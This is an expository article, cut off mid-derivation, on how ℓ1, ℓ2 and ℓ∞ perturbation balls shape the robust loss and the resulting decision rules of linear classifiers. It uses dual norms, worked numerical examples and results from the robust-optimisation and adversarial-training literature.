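# Choosing the norm of an uncertainty set for robust classifiers: ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations

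## What is an uncertainty set, and what shapes do the three norms give it?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. Ordinary training aims to produce a rule that makes few mistakes on labelled examples. Such a rule can be very accurate on new inputs of the same kind and still change its answer when someone alters an input slightly. The best-known examples are neural networks that classify images, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Robust training aims to prevent this by producing a rule that gives the correct label to each training input and to every version of it altered by a change from a chosen set. This set of changes is called the *uncertainty set*, or perturbation set.

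Whoever trains the classifier has to specify the uncertainty set in advance. It is usually a ball, meaning all changes whose size is at most some radius ε. The three common ways to measure that size, the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, produce balls with quite different shapes. The choice of norm changes the loss that training minimises, and so changes the resulting classifier.

### The classifier and its loss

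The effects of that choice are easiest to see in a binary linear classifier, where many of them have exact formulas. An input x is a list of d numbers, its features: word counts for an email, pixel intensities for an image. The classifier has one weight per feature, which together form a vector w, and an offset b. It predicts

$$\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot x+b),$$

where w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight. Inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a line when there are two features, a plane when there are three and a hyperplane beyond that. The weights fix the direction of the boundary and the offset fixes its position.

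The true label y is either +1 or −1. The *margin* of an example is y(w·x + b), the label times the score. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a large one means the score is well on the correct side of zero. Doubling w and b doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so the margin is not yet a distance.

A loss turns the margin m into a penalty. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is max(0, 1 − m), and the logistic loss, used in logistic regression, is log(1 + e^(−m)). At margins of 2, 0 and −2, the hinge loss is 0, 1 and 3, while the logistic loss is about 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13. The two behave alike on bad mistakes, but the logistic loss never reaches zero. The hinge loss also has a kink at m = 1, where its slope jumps, while the logistic loss is smooth everywhere.

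Both losses are convex, and neither increases as the margin grows, so an attacker who wants to raise the loss only has to reduce the margin. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) set up the robust problem for any smooth loss with these two properties, and give the logistic and squared hinge losses as examples.

### Training against the worst change

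Suppose there are n training examples, and let δ stand for a change to an input. Robust training solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{loss}\big(y_i\,(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\big).$$

For a fixed classifier and a single example, the inner maximum is the largest loss that any change δ in the ball can cause, called the *robust loss* at that example. The outer minimum is the lowest average robust loss that any choice of w and b can achieve. At ε = 0 the ball shrinks to a point and the problem is ordinary training again. The norm appears only in the condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε under the inner maximum, so the shape of the ball affects the classifier only through that condition. For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has a simple closed form and the whole problem stays convex, but neither is true for a neural network.

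The form of the problem comes from robust optimisation, a branch of operations research about decisions that depend on uncertain data. Stochastic optimisation, the older approach, assumes a probability distribution for the data. Robust optimisation assumes only that the data lie somewhere in a set, and looks for a decision that works for every point in that set. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) identifies Soyster's 1973 paper as the first published study. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, attribute the surge of interest in the field to work by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski and by El Ghaoui and colleagues in the late 1990s, and to faster algorithms for convex problems.

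The shape of the set already mattered in that literature. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of an investor with ten risky assets. An ellipsoidal set of possible returns leads to a second-order cone programme, a kind of convex problem. A set that limits both each asset's shortfall and the total weight of the shortfalls leads to a linear programme. The second set tended to produce cautious portfolios on the original data, but its trade-off between return and risk of loss hardly changed when the researchers perturbed the returns by up to 2 per cent.

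Robust classifiers followed from about 2002. Most of the early ones gave every training example its own disturbance and let all the disturbances be as bad as possible at once, as in the formula above. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, objected that this is too pessimistic about noise and bounded the total disturbance instead. They call the earlier sets "box-type", which refers to the independence of the examples, not to the ℓ∞ cube. If no hyperplane separates the two classes, their version with the hinge loss reduces to ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of w. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) explains that the norm of the set then determines the norm of the penalty. Assuming the worst for every example is easier to defend when the disturbance is an attack, since an attacker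 at test time can alter each input separately and use the full radius on every one.

Later work extended to neural networks. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) showed that the existing practice of training networks on deliberately altered examples was an approximate form of robust optimisation, with a small ball around each training point as the uncertainty set. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built their method around the min-max problem and traced its form to the statistician Abraham Wald. They wanted a set that captures which images look alike to a person, and chose the ℓ∞ ball as a natural first choice while calling for richer sets.

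### The three balls

For a change δ with entries δ₁, …, δ_d, the three norms are

- ℓ1: the sum of the absolute entries, |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|;
- ℓ2: the ordinary length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²);
- ℓ∞: the largest absolute entry.

With two features, the ℓ1 ball of radius ε is a diamond with corners on the axes at distance ε from the centre. The ℓ2 ball is a disc, and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes and corners at (±ε, ±ε). The diamond is also a square, turned by 45 degrees, but with three features the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls have different shapes. The ℓ1 ball becomes an octahedron, with 6 corners, 12 edges and 8 triangular faces, and the ℓ∞ ball becomes a cube, with 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 square faces. The ℓ2 ball is round in every dimension and has no corners, edges or flat faces.

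In d dimensions the octahedron generalises to the cross-polytope, which has 2d corners and 2^d flat faces. The hypercube has 2^d corners and 2d flat faces. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, the ℓ1 ball has 6,144 corners and the ℓ∞ ball has 2^3072, a number with 925 digits.

At a corner of the ℓ1 ball, one feature changes by the full radius ε and the others stay fixed. The ball also contains changes to several features, but their absolute values must sum to at most ε. At a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, every feature changes by ε, because the limit applies to each feature separately. The ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the change equally in every direction. It allows a large change to one feature or small changes to many, and the total change can be larger when it is spread out. For example, a change of ε to one feature has the same length as a change of ε/10 to each of a hundred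 features.

Shaham and colleagues describe the same contrast from the attacker's side. To first order, the most harmful change in an ℓ∞ ball moves every feature by the same amount, up or down. In an ℓ2 ball it follows the gradient of the loss, and in an ℓ1 ball it alters only the one or few features to which the loss is most sensitive.

Allowing only a few features to change limits the number of non-zero entries in δ, which is not quite what the ℓ1 ball does. The set of all changes to at most t features is not convex, and most methods for proving robustness need convex sets. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) show how this set relates to the ℓ1 ball in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*. If every feature runs from −1 to 1 and the input sits at 0, the smallest convex set that contains all permitted changes to at most t features is the ℓ1 ball of radius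 t, cut off where it leaves the permitted range. Without the cut, a ball with t = 10 would have corners that change one feature by 10, although the range only allows a change of 1.

### Equal radii

At the same radius ε, the ℓ1 ball lies within the ℓ2 ball, which lies within the ℓ∞ ball. Squaring the sum of the absolute entries of δ gives the sum of the squared entries plus cross terms that cannot be negative, so the ℓ1 norm is at least as large as the ℓ2 norm. The sum of squares includes the square of the largest entry in absolute value, so the ℓ2 norm is at least as large as the ℓ∞ norm. A change with ℓ1 norm at most ε therefore also has ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms at most ε.

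The three boundaries touch only where a single feature changes by exactly ε, at the corners of the cross-polytope and the centres of the hypercube's faces. At equal radius, the sets therefore allow the same changes to any one feature and differ only in which changes to several features they allow. This difference grows quickly with the number of features, as the volumes of the balls of radius 1 show.

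| Number of features | ℓ1 ball | ℓ2 ball | ℓ∞ ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.14 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4.19 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.00028 | 2.55 | 1,024 |

The volumes in the ℓ∞ column are 2^d, and those in the ℓ1 column are 2^d/d!, a special case of a formula that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove. In ten dimensions, a random point in the hypercube has about a 1 in 400 chance of lying in the Euclidean ball and a 1 in 3.6 million chance of lying in the cross-polytope. Nearly all of the hypercube's volume consists of perturbations that change many features at once.

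Volume exaggerates the difference in threat, however. The robust loss depends on the single worst point of the set, so what counts for a linear classifier is how far the ball reaches in the harmful direction. That has a much tighter limit. The norm inequalities also run the other way, with a factor that depends on d:

$$\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty,\qquad \|\delta\|_1\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_2\le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

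In ten dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball reaches at most ten times as far in any direction as the ℓ1 ball of the same radius. It still contains the ℓ2 ball of that radius, which contains the ℓ1 ball. So for any classifier, linear or not, the worst loss over the ℓ∞ ball is at least the worst loss over the ℓ2 ball, which is at least the worst loss over the ℓ1 ball. Lower robust accuracy under ℓ∞ at equal radius is therefore not evidence that the classifier is especially weak against ℓ∞ perturbations.

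### Converting a radius

A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, three per pixel, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A common ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight steps on the standard 255-step brightness scale. At a corner of the ℓ∞ ball with this radius, every value has changed by eight steps. That change has an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255, about 1.74, and an ℓ1 length of 3072 × 8/255, about 96. To reach the corner, an ℓ2 ball would therefore need a radius about 55 times as large as the ℓ∞ radius, and an ℓ1 ball would need one 3,072 times as large.

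One response is to rescale, as *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) does when it uses the factor √d to put ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations on the same overall magnitude. The boundaries of the rescaled balls meet only at the corners of the hypercube. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 contains every change of up to eight steps per value, but it also allows three values to go all the way from 0 to 1. An ℓ1 ball of radius 96 allows 96 values to do so. In ten dimensions, the smallest Euclidean ball around a hypercube has about 249 times the hypercube's volume. No conversion factor can make two different shapes equal, so a ball that covers all of the original set also admits changes that the original set excludes.

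Researchers choose a separate radius for each norm. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models* (2021) uses 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. For an image with 3,072 values, these radii allow the following changes, measured in brightness steps.

| Uncertainty set | Largest change to one value alone | Largest equal change to all values |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, radius 12 | 255 (the full range) | about 1 |
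| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | about 127 | about 2.3 |
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 8 | 8 |

The order in the first column is the reverse of the order in the second, so none of the three sets contains another. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, give the general condition for two balls not to contain each other. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the ℓ1 radius must lie between the ℓ∞ radius and d times the ℓ∞ radius, which here means between 0.031 and 96. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the upper limit on the ℓ2 radius is √d times the ℓ∞ radius, or 1.74. For ℓ1 and ℓ2, the upper limit on the ℓ1 radius is √d times the ℓ2 radius, or about 28. Outside these limits, one ball contains the other, so robustness to the larger set implies robustness to the smaller one.

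These balls may not resemble disturbances that occur in the world, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, counts both the norm and the radius among the modelling assumptions. Attacks exploit the difference between the shapes. Croce and Hein attacked normally trained networks within ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls that met their condition, and no successful change found in one ball lay in the other.

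## How does the shape of the set enter the robust loss?

For a linear classifier, the shape of the uncertainty set affects the robust loss only through the largest drop in the margin that an allowed change can cause. This drop depends on the weights, the norm and the radius, but not on the training example. The result assumes that the score is linear in the input and that the loss h never increases as the margin grows.

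### The dual norm

Take a fixed classifier and an example (x, y) with margin m = y(w·x + b). After a change δ, the margin is

$$y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=m+y\,(w\cdot\delta).$$

The change δ appears only in the second term, which does not involve x. The attacker lowers the margin most by choosing the δ that makes y(w·δ) most negative. This choice does not depend on h, so the same δ is worst for the hinge loss, the logistic loss and any other loss of this kind.

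Each of the three balls is symmetric: if it contains δ, it also contains −δ. The most negative value of y(w·δ) is therefore minus the largest value of w·δ, whichever label the example has. A ball of radius ε is the unit ball scaled by ε, so this largest value is ε times

$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|u\|\le 1} w\cdot u .$$

This quantity is the *dual norm* of w, the largest inner product of w with any point of the unit ball. Substituting it gives the robust loss:

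$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} h\big(y\,(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b)\big)=h\big(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

The robust loss no longer contains a maximisation over δ. It is the ordinary loss evaluated at a lower margin, the robust margin m − ε‖w‖\*. Ribeiro and colleagues state the formula for an arbitrary norm and give a counterpart for regression. In regression, an error in either direction increases the loss, so the attacker pushes the prediction further in the direction of its existing error, and the absolute error grows by ε‖w‖\*.

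The formula also shows why the training problem stays convex. A dual norm is a norm, so it is a convex function of the weights, and the robust margin is therefore concave in w and b. Applying a convex, nonincreasing loss to a concave function gives a convex function.

### The worst change in each ball

One derives the dual norm for a particular ball by bounding w·δ from above and then finding a δ in the ball that attains the bound.

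In the ℓ1 ball, the changes to all features share one budget, ε. Each unit of change to feature j changes the score by the absolute value of its weight, so the attacker can change the score most by putting all of ε on the feature with the largest absolute weight. The dual norm is that largest absolute weight, the ℓ∞ norm of w. If several features tie, any split of the budget among them has the same effect.

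For the ℓ2 ball, Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which w·δ is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, with equality only if they point the same way. The worst change is a step of length ε along w, towards the boundary and at right angles to it, because any sideways movement would use up length without changing the score. The dual norm is the ordinary length of w, so the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

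In the ℓ∞ ball, each feature can move by up to ε regardless of the others, so the worst change moves every feature by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. This lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm of w.

How much these three dual norms differ depends on how the weights are spread. They are equal if only one weight is non-zero. If d weights all have the same absolute value a, the dual norms are a for the ℓ1 ball, a√d for the ℓ2 ball and ad for the ℓ∞ ball. With 784 such weights, one for each pixel of an image, the ratio is 1 to 28 to 784. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this growth with the number of features to explain why even linear classifiers are vulnerable, since many changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

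They demonstrated this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. A logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6 per cent of the images. Changing every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99 per cent. The worst change is the same for all examples with the same label, so one pattern of increases and decreases worked for all the 3s and its reverse for all the 7s. A human observer could not recognise any connection between the pattern and the difference between the two digits.

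Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method to compute the worst change. It moves each feature by ε in the direction given by the sign of the loss's gradient. In a linear classifier that gradient is a multiple of w, so the method finds the exact worst change in the ℓ∞ ball. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that attacks with many smaller steps therefore have no advantage on linear classifiers. In a neural network the gradient varies with the input, so the single step only approximates the worst change.

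### A worked example

Suppose w = (4, 3) and b = −1, and a positive example lies at x = (1, 1). Its margin is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6. With radius ε = 1, the three sets give the following results.

| Uncertainty set | Worst change | Changed input | Dual norm of w | Robust margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | – | 6 | 0.002 |
| ℓ1 ball | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.127 |
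| ℓ2 ball | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0.2, 0.4) | 5 | 1 | 0.313 |
| ℓ∞ ball | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 7 | −1 | 1.313 |

Putting the whole ℓ1 budget on the second feature would lower the margin by only 3, and splitting it evenly would lower it by 3.5. The ℓ2 step lowers the margin by 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5. Only the ℓ∞ ball is large enough for the attacker to change the prediction.

The prediction stays the same under every allowed change as long as ε‖w‖\* is smaller than the margin m. The ratio m/‖w‖\* is therefore the distance from the example to the boundary, measured in the norm of the set. Here the distance is 1.5 in the ℓ1 norm, 1.2 in the ℓ2 norm and about 0.86 in the ℓ∞ norm. Doubling w and b doubles both the margin and the dual norm, so the distance does not change.

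The weight vector (5, 0) has the same length as (4, 3), but all three of its dual norms are 5. At equal margins, (4, 3) has the lower robust loss under the ℓ1 ball, (5, 0) has the lower robust loss under the ℓ∞ ball, and their losses are equal under the ℓ2 ball. Training can therefore produce different boundaries under different sets.

With more than two classes, a linear classifier has one weight vector per class and predicts the class with the highest score. A perturbation can reduce the correct class's lead over a rival by at most ε times the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors. For Euclidean balls, Ginodi uses this bound to derive an exact robust version of the multiclass hinge loss. Ribeiro and colleagues leave the multiclass version of logistic regression to future work.

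### The norm inside the loss

With the inner maximum solved, robust training of a linear classifier becomes

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} h\big(m_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big),$$

where mᵢ is the margin of example i. For the ℓ∞ ball and the logistic loss, each term is log(1 + exp(−mᵢ + ε‖w‖₁)). Goodfellow and colleagues derived this expression in 2014, and it is still the starting point for research on how training behaves, as in Feng and Paudice (2026), *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. The same algebra applies to the last layer of a neural network if that layer is linear and the ball surrounds the layer's input instead of the original image, a case that *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) works out for the hinge and logistic losses.

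The expression resembles regularisation, a standard remedy for overfitting that adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(m_i)+\lambda\|w\|_* .$$

The robust problem puts the norm inside the loss, so its effect on each example depends on the margin, whereas the penalty in the regularised problem has the same effect however well the classifier fits the examples. The next table shows how much the loss rises at several margins for the ℓ2 ball in the worked example, where ε‖w‖\* = 5. A separate penalty with λ = 1 would add 5 in every row.

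| Margin before the attack | Rise in hinge loss | Rise in logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5 | 4.87 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.08 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.007 |

For the hinge loss, an example with a margin of 1 or less incurs the full penalty. The penalty shrinks steadily as the margin grows from 1 to 1 + ε‖w‖\*. Beyond that point the norm has no effect, because even the worst perturbation leaves the margin above 1. The logistic loss has no such cut-off, but the penalty soon becomes negligible as the margin grows. Correctly classified examples far from the boundary therefore do almost nothing to keep the weights small.

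Goodfellow and colleagues considered this an advantage over an added ℓ1 penalty, or "weight decay", because the inner penalty can fade once the classifier makes confident predictions, whereas weight decay still penalizes the model for damage an attacker could no longer do. They added that a model that underfits its data never becomes that confident, and robust training makes it underfit more. With several classes, weight decay overestimates the damage further, because it treats each class score as if the attacker could shift it independently, although the same change to the input shifts all of them.

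They also reported an experiment with neural networks on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, and the training error stayed above 5 per cent. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but brought no benefit. The result illustrates the difference in strength, but it does not test the formula, because the networks were not linear and the penalty covered only one layer.

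*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) disputes how much the difference matters. A newly initialised model fits badly, so its examples lie where the logistic loss is nearly linear, and there the inner penalty acts as if it were added to the loss. At ε = 0.25, much of training takes place in this region. The paper also argues that although weight decay never switches off, this is no real limitation if the coefficient is tuned carefully. The table is consistent with both positions, since the logistic loss rises by 4.87 out of a possible 5 at a margin of −2 but by almost nothing at a margin of 10. The practical difference depends on how many training examples end up with large margins.

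### A budget shared by all examples

The penalty moves outside the loss exactly when the attacker has a total budget c to divide among the training examples at will, as in the model of Xu and colleagues. They proved that, if no hyperplane separates the two classes, every choice of w and b satisfies

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\big)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,1-m_i)+c\,\|w\|_* .$$

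The left side is the worst-case total hinge loss, and the right side is the ordinary total plus a penalty. They are equal for every classifier, so the same classifiers minimise both. The paper measures the changes with the dual norm and the weights with the original norm. This gives the same result because the dual of a dual norm is the original norm.

The proof bounds the worst case from above and then gives an attack that reaches the bound. Suppose the attacker perturbs each example i by a vector of norm cᵢ, where the cᵢ sum to at most c. The example's margin falls by at most cᵢ‖w‖\*, and its hinge loss rises by at most one unit for each unit of margin lost. The total loss therefore rises by at most c‖w‖\*, however the attacker divides c among the examples. To reach this bound, the attacker uses all of c on one misclassified example. Its hinge loss is already on the sloping part, so the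 loss rises by exactly c‖w‖\*.

The second step requires a misclassified example, which every classifier has when the data are not separable. If a classifier gives every example a margin above 1, the attacker must use part of the budget to bring one margin down to 1 before the loss rises above zero. The penalised sum is then only an upper bound on the worst loss.

The robust and penalised problems have different solutions in a small separable case. Suppose a positive example lies at 2 and a negative one at −2 on a line, and c = 1. With w = 1 and b = 0, both margins are 2. No division of the budget can push either margin below 1, so the worst total loss is zero. The penalised objective is 1 for the same w and b. It reaches its minimum of 0.5 at w = 0.5, where the robust loss is also 0.5.

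The result is the same whether the attacker may split the budget across examples or must use it all on one, because the worst attack uses a single example. It is also the same for a range of rules in between. The theorem applies not only to norm balls but to any bounded, symmetric set that contains zero, such as an ellipsoid. The penalty is then the largest inner product between w and a point in the set.

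*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* shows that the theorem leads to an existing version of the support vector machine for each of the three balls. A budget in the ℓ2 norm gives the standard machine, one in the ℓ1 norm gives the infinity-norm machine, and one in the ℓ∞ norm gives the 1-norm machine. The standard machine usually penalises the squared length of w, but Xu and colleagues note that this is equivalent to penalising the length itself, up to a change in the coefficient.

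Similar results already existed for regression. According to *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017), the first was apparently by El Ghaoui and Lebret, who linked robust least squares to Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises the Euclidean size of the coefficients.

The equality of Xu and colleagues is specific to the hinge loss. The logistic loss rises by less than one unit per unit of margin lost, so an attack on a misclassified example adds less than c‖w‖\* to the loss. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) obtains an exact added penalty for both losses by using a different attacker, who can move fractions of an example. The budget limits the fraction moved times the distance, summed over the data, which is a form of Wasserstein distance between the original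 and altered data. The attacker can move a tiny fraction of one example extremely far, where the loss rises at almost the full rate and any flat stretch hardly matters, so the theorem needs no separability condition. However, this worst case poorly describes an attacker who makes a small change to each input. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that this approach and the classical robust one agree for classification when the data satisfy a separability condition.

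### Which attacker is more pessimistic?

Xu and colleagues regard separate budgets for every example as too conservative, while Goodfellow and colleagues regard the added penalty as the more pessimistic of the two. These claims are compatible because each comparison holds different things fixed. We can see this with three examples whose margins are 6, 3 and −2, keeping ‖w‖\* = 5.

| Attacker's budget | Loss at margin 6 | Loss at margin 3 | Loss at margin −2 | Total hinge loss |
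|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 in total | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 for each example | 0 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 in total | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

Xu and colleagues compare a shared budget of 1 with a separate budget of 1 for each example. With n examples, the separate budgets allow n times as much total change, or three times as much here, so the robust loss is higher. Goodfellow and colleagues compare penalties with the same coefficient per example, which corresponds to a shared budget of 3. The attacker can concentrate that budget on the misclassified example instead of using a third of it on one that is too far from the boundary to affect the loss.

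The appropriate model depends on the disturbance. Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ordinary regularisation often did better than separate budgets against neutral noise. Such noise rarely pushes every example in its worst direction at once, but an attacker at test time can. The radius ε may also be easier to set than the budget c, because it describes a change to one input, which someone may be able to estimate, for example from a sensor's precision. Ginodi considers c hard to tune because it describes the whole training set.

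Xu and colleagues call a set "box-type" when each example has its own budget, as in the third row of the table. The ball around each example can be a cross-polytope, a Euclidean ball or a hypercube. Ginodi likewise uses "box-uncertainty" for a model in which each example moves within its own ball, and associates it with Euclidean distance.

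## Which decision rule does each set produce?

Each uncertainty set penalises a different norm of the weights, so each favours a different linear rule. The best rule has an exact form when a hyperplane separates the training examples or when the two classes follow overlapping Gaussian distributions.

### The most robust rule for separable data

If one hyperplane classifies every training example correctly, many others usually do too. A natural choice among them is the one that keeps every prediction correct up to the largest radius. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, take this definition from the robust optimisation literature, along with the result that the most robust linear classifier solves

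$$\min_{w,b}\ \|w\|_*\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The proof starts from the distance of each example to the boundary, which is its margin mᵢ divided by ‖w‖\*. Every prediction stays correct as long as ε is below the smallest of these distances,

$$\frac{\min_i m_i}{\|w\|_*}.$$

Rescaling w and b does not change this ratio, so we can scale every separating classifier until its smallest margin is exactly 1. Its radius is then 1/‖w‖\*, so the classifier with the smallest dual norm has the largest radius. The constraint in the problem above only requires margins of at least 1, but the smallest margin at the solution is still exactly 1, because if all the margins exceeded 1, scaling the classifier down slightly would reduce its dual norm without breaking the constraint.

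For the ℓ2 ball, the problem is the original support vector machine for separable data. For the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, it is the same problem with a different norm. None of the three problems includes a loss function, and only the examples closest to the boundary affect the answer.

Robust training at a fixed radius does not always find this classifier, because it minimises the average loss. Faghri and colleagues point out that a rule that misclassifies one example but has large margins on all the others can have a lower average loss than a rule that classifies every example correctly but with small margins. Some ordinary training algorithms do reach the most robust rule for a particular norm, even though their objective includes no adversarial perturbations.

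### Two points and three boundaries

Suppose the training set consists of a positive example at (2, 1) and a negative example at (−2, −1). Their margins are 2w₁ + w₂ + b and 2w₁ + w₂ − b. Both can be at least 1 only if 2w₁ + w₂ is at least 1, and the dual norm of w is smallest when 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 and b = 0. The three sets then differ only in the dual norm used to measure w.

- For the ℓ∞ set, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. A unit of weight adds 2 to the margin if it goes on the first feature and 1 if it goes on the second, so all of it should go on the first. The solution is (1/2, 0).
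- For the ℓ2 set, the dual norm is the ordinary length. The shortest vector that satisfies the constraint points from the origin towards the positive example, which gives (2/5, 1/5).
- For the ℓ1 set, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. Raising the smaller weight to match the larger one adds to the margin at no cost, so the weights should be equal. The solution is (1/3, 1/3).

Only the direction of w affects predictions, so we can write the three rules as (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1). The next table gives the radius up to which each rule classifies both points correctly.

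| Weights | Boundary | Radius in ℓ1 | Radius in ℓ2 | Radius in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), best for ℓ∞ | x₁ = 0 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| (2, 1), best for ℓ2 | 2x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 2.5 | **2.24** | 1.67 |
| (1, 1), best for ℓ1 | x₁ + x₂ = 0 | **3** | 2.12 | 1.5 |

The rule for the ℓ∞ set ignores the second feature, even though that feature alone would separate the two points. Using it would give an ℓ∞ attacker a second way to lower the score. With equal weights, a change of a given size by an ℓ1 attacker lowers the score by the same amount whichever feature it targets.

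The same rules follow from drawing a ball around each point and enlarging both until they touch. The squares meet along a vertical edge, the discs meet at a single point, and the diamonds meet along a sloping edge. In each case the boundary runs between the two balls. They touch when the radius equals the norm of (2, 1), which is 2 for the squares, 2.24 for the discs and 3 for the diamonds. The origin then lies in both balls, and a classifier can give it only one label, so no classifier, linear or not, can protect both points at a larger radius.

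The most robust rule need not be unique. If the two points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the squares meet at a corner, and many lines pass between them. For example, the rules (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all have an ℓ∞ radius of 1. With ℓ2 perturbations, the sets are discs, and only one line passes between them when they touch.

Faghri and colleagues checked the correspondence on synthetic separable data with more features than examples. They trained linear classifiers with a penalty on the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm of the weights, then attacked each classifier and recorded the largest radius at which no attack succeeded. The ℓ1 penalty gave the largest radius against ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ2 penalty against ℓ2 attacks, and the ℓ∞ penalty against ℓ1 attacks. The differences grew with the number of features per example, because more features leave more separating hyperplanes to choose from.

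### When a change alters the true label

The radii in the table count every change that flips a prediction, including changes that make an input resemble the other class. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study an attacker who must leave the true score unchanged. If the true score is linear with weights w⋆, and neither rule has an offset, such an attacker can flip the prediction at x exactly when

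$$\varepsilon\,\min_{\nu}\|w-\nu w_\star\|_*\ \ge\ |w\cdot x| .$$

The minimum is over all numbers ν. It removes as much of w as possible along the true weights, because changing the score in that direction would also change the true score. Setting ν = 0 gives the ordinary condition, so the restricted attacker needs at least as large a radius as before.

Requiring the attacker to preserve the true score can reverse the order of the rules. Suppose the true weights are (2, 1). At the two training points, such an attacker using ℓ∞ perturbations needs a radius of 4 to defeat the rule (1, 0) and 6 to defeat (1, 1), and cannot defeat (2, 1) at any radius. The rule (1, 0) had the largest ordinary ℓ∞ radius of the three, but it is now the easiest to defeat. The ordinary calculation therefore identifies the right rule only if no perturbation in the ball should change the label. Vilucchio and colleagues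 nevertheless recommend penalising the dual norm, because it is an upper bound on the minimum above and can be used without knowing the true weights.

### The best rule for two Gaussian classes

Real classes often overlap, and then every rule makes some errors. In a simple model of this, the classes y = ±1 are equally likely, and an input from class y is the class mean yμ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each feature. The best offset is zero by symmetry.

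The margin of a random example is then Gaussian, with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The worst change subtracts ε‖w‖\* from it. The robust error, the probability of misclassification under the worst allowed change, is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

$$s(w)=\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_*}{\sigma\|w\|_2}.$$

The best linear rule maximizes s(w), which involves a trade-off between two norms. The dual norm measures what the attacker can do and depends on the set, while the ℓ2 norm measures the effect of the noise and is the same for all three sets.

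Let z be the point of the ball that is closest to μ in ordinary distance, called the projection of μ onto the ball. Since z lies in the ball, ε‖w‖\* is at least w·z. It follows that

$$w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\ \le\ w\cdot(\mu-z)\ \le\ \|w\|_2\,\|\mu-z\|_2 ,$$

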